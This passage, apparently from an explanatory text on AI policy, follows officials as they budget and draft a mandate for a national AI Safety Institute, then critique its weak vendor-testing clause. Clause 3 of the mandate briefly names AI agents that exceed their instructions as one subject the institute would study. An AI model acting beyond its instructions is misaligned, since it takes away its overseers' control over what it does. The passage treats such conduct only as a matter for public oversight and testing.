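| Reserve for researchers' own questions | | | | | Public staff and outside researchers | 2.0 |

Needing secrecy or legal authority is a reason to keep a task inside the state, while needing independence is a reason to move it out. Investigation needs all three, so the officials keep it in the state and give the person in charge a fixed term to protect their independence. They split testing between public staff, who examine the AI systems that the country's own services use, and outside evaluators, who do the specialist work that the country can't staff all year.

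If each public employee costs €150,000, the plan funds 20 testers, 15 investigators and 20 advisers for €8.25 million. That leaves €3 million in the testing budget, split equally between computing and outside evaluators, and €1.25 million in the investigation budget for secure rooms and on-call specialists. Fifteen investigators would be too many in a quiet year, so between incidents they repeat a sample of the outside evaluators' tests.

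The officials then draft a mandate:

1. Parliament establishes the National AI Safety Institute by law. Ministers may publish priorities for it once a year, but may not choose, change or stop an individual study or investigation. The director serves one six-year term, and only Parliament can end it early.
2. The institute serves the health ministry, the benefits agency, the energy regulator and the cyber security agency. Each sends it written questions every year and replies publicly to its findings within 90 days.
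3. The institute studies dangerous capabilities of AI models, failures of AI in public services, and AI agents that exceed their instructions. It does not promote the AI industry or study the effect of AI on jobs, which remains the duty of the national statistics office.
4. Any company that sells an AI system to a public body must let the institute test the version it sells. After a serious incident, investigators may demand records and interview staff.
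5. The institute publishes each report within 60 days of finishing it. It may withhold classified material and details that would help an attacker, but must say that it has done so. Parliament's auditor checks the omissions.
6. The institute accepts no money from AI developers, their executives or their staff. It may use free model credits if it publishes their value and source.
7. Parliament commits €20 million a year for five years. The institute reserves 10% for questions that its researchers and outside applicants propose, and may not move this money to other work.
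8. In the third year, independent reviewers report on the quality of the research and on whether the four users acted on it. Parliament votes on renewal in the fourth year. If it votes to close the institute, the cyber security agency takes over open investigations and confidential records.

The draft's fourth clause is weak because it relies on the country's value as a customer, and a large American developer might give up a small contract rather than let foreign testers examine an unreleased model. The developer could also sell through a local reseller, so the duty has to be tied to the model, not just to the company that signs the contract. The €3.5 million would cover a break-in at one hospital, but probably not a long dispute with a developer over its records. For that, the government would need a separate emergency fund that the director could draw on without asking the minister whose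 department bought the system.
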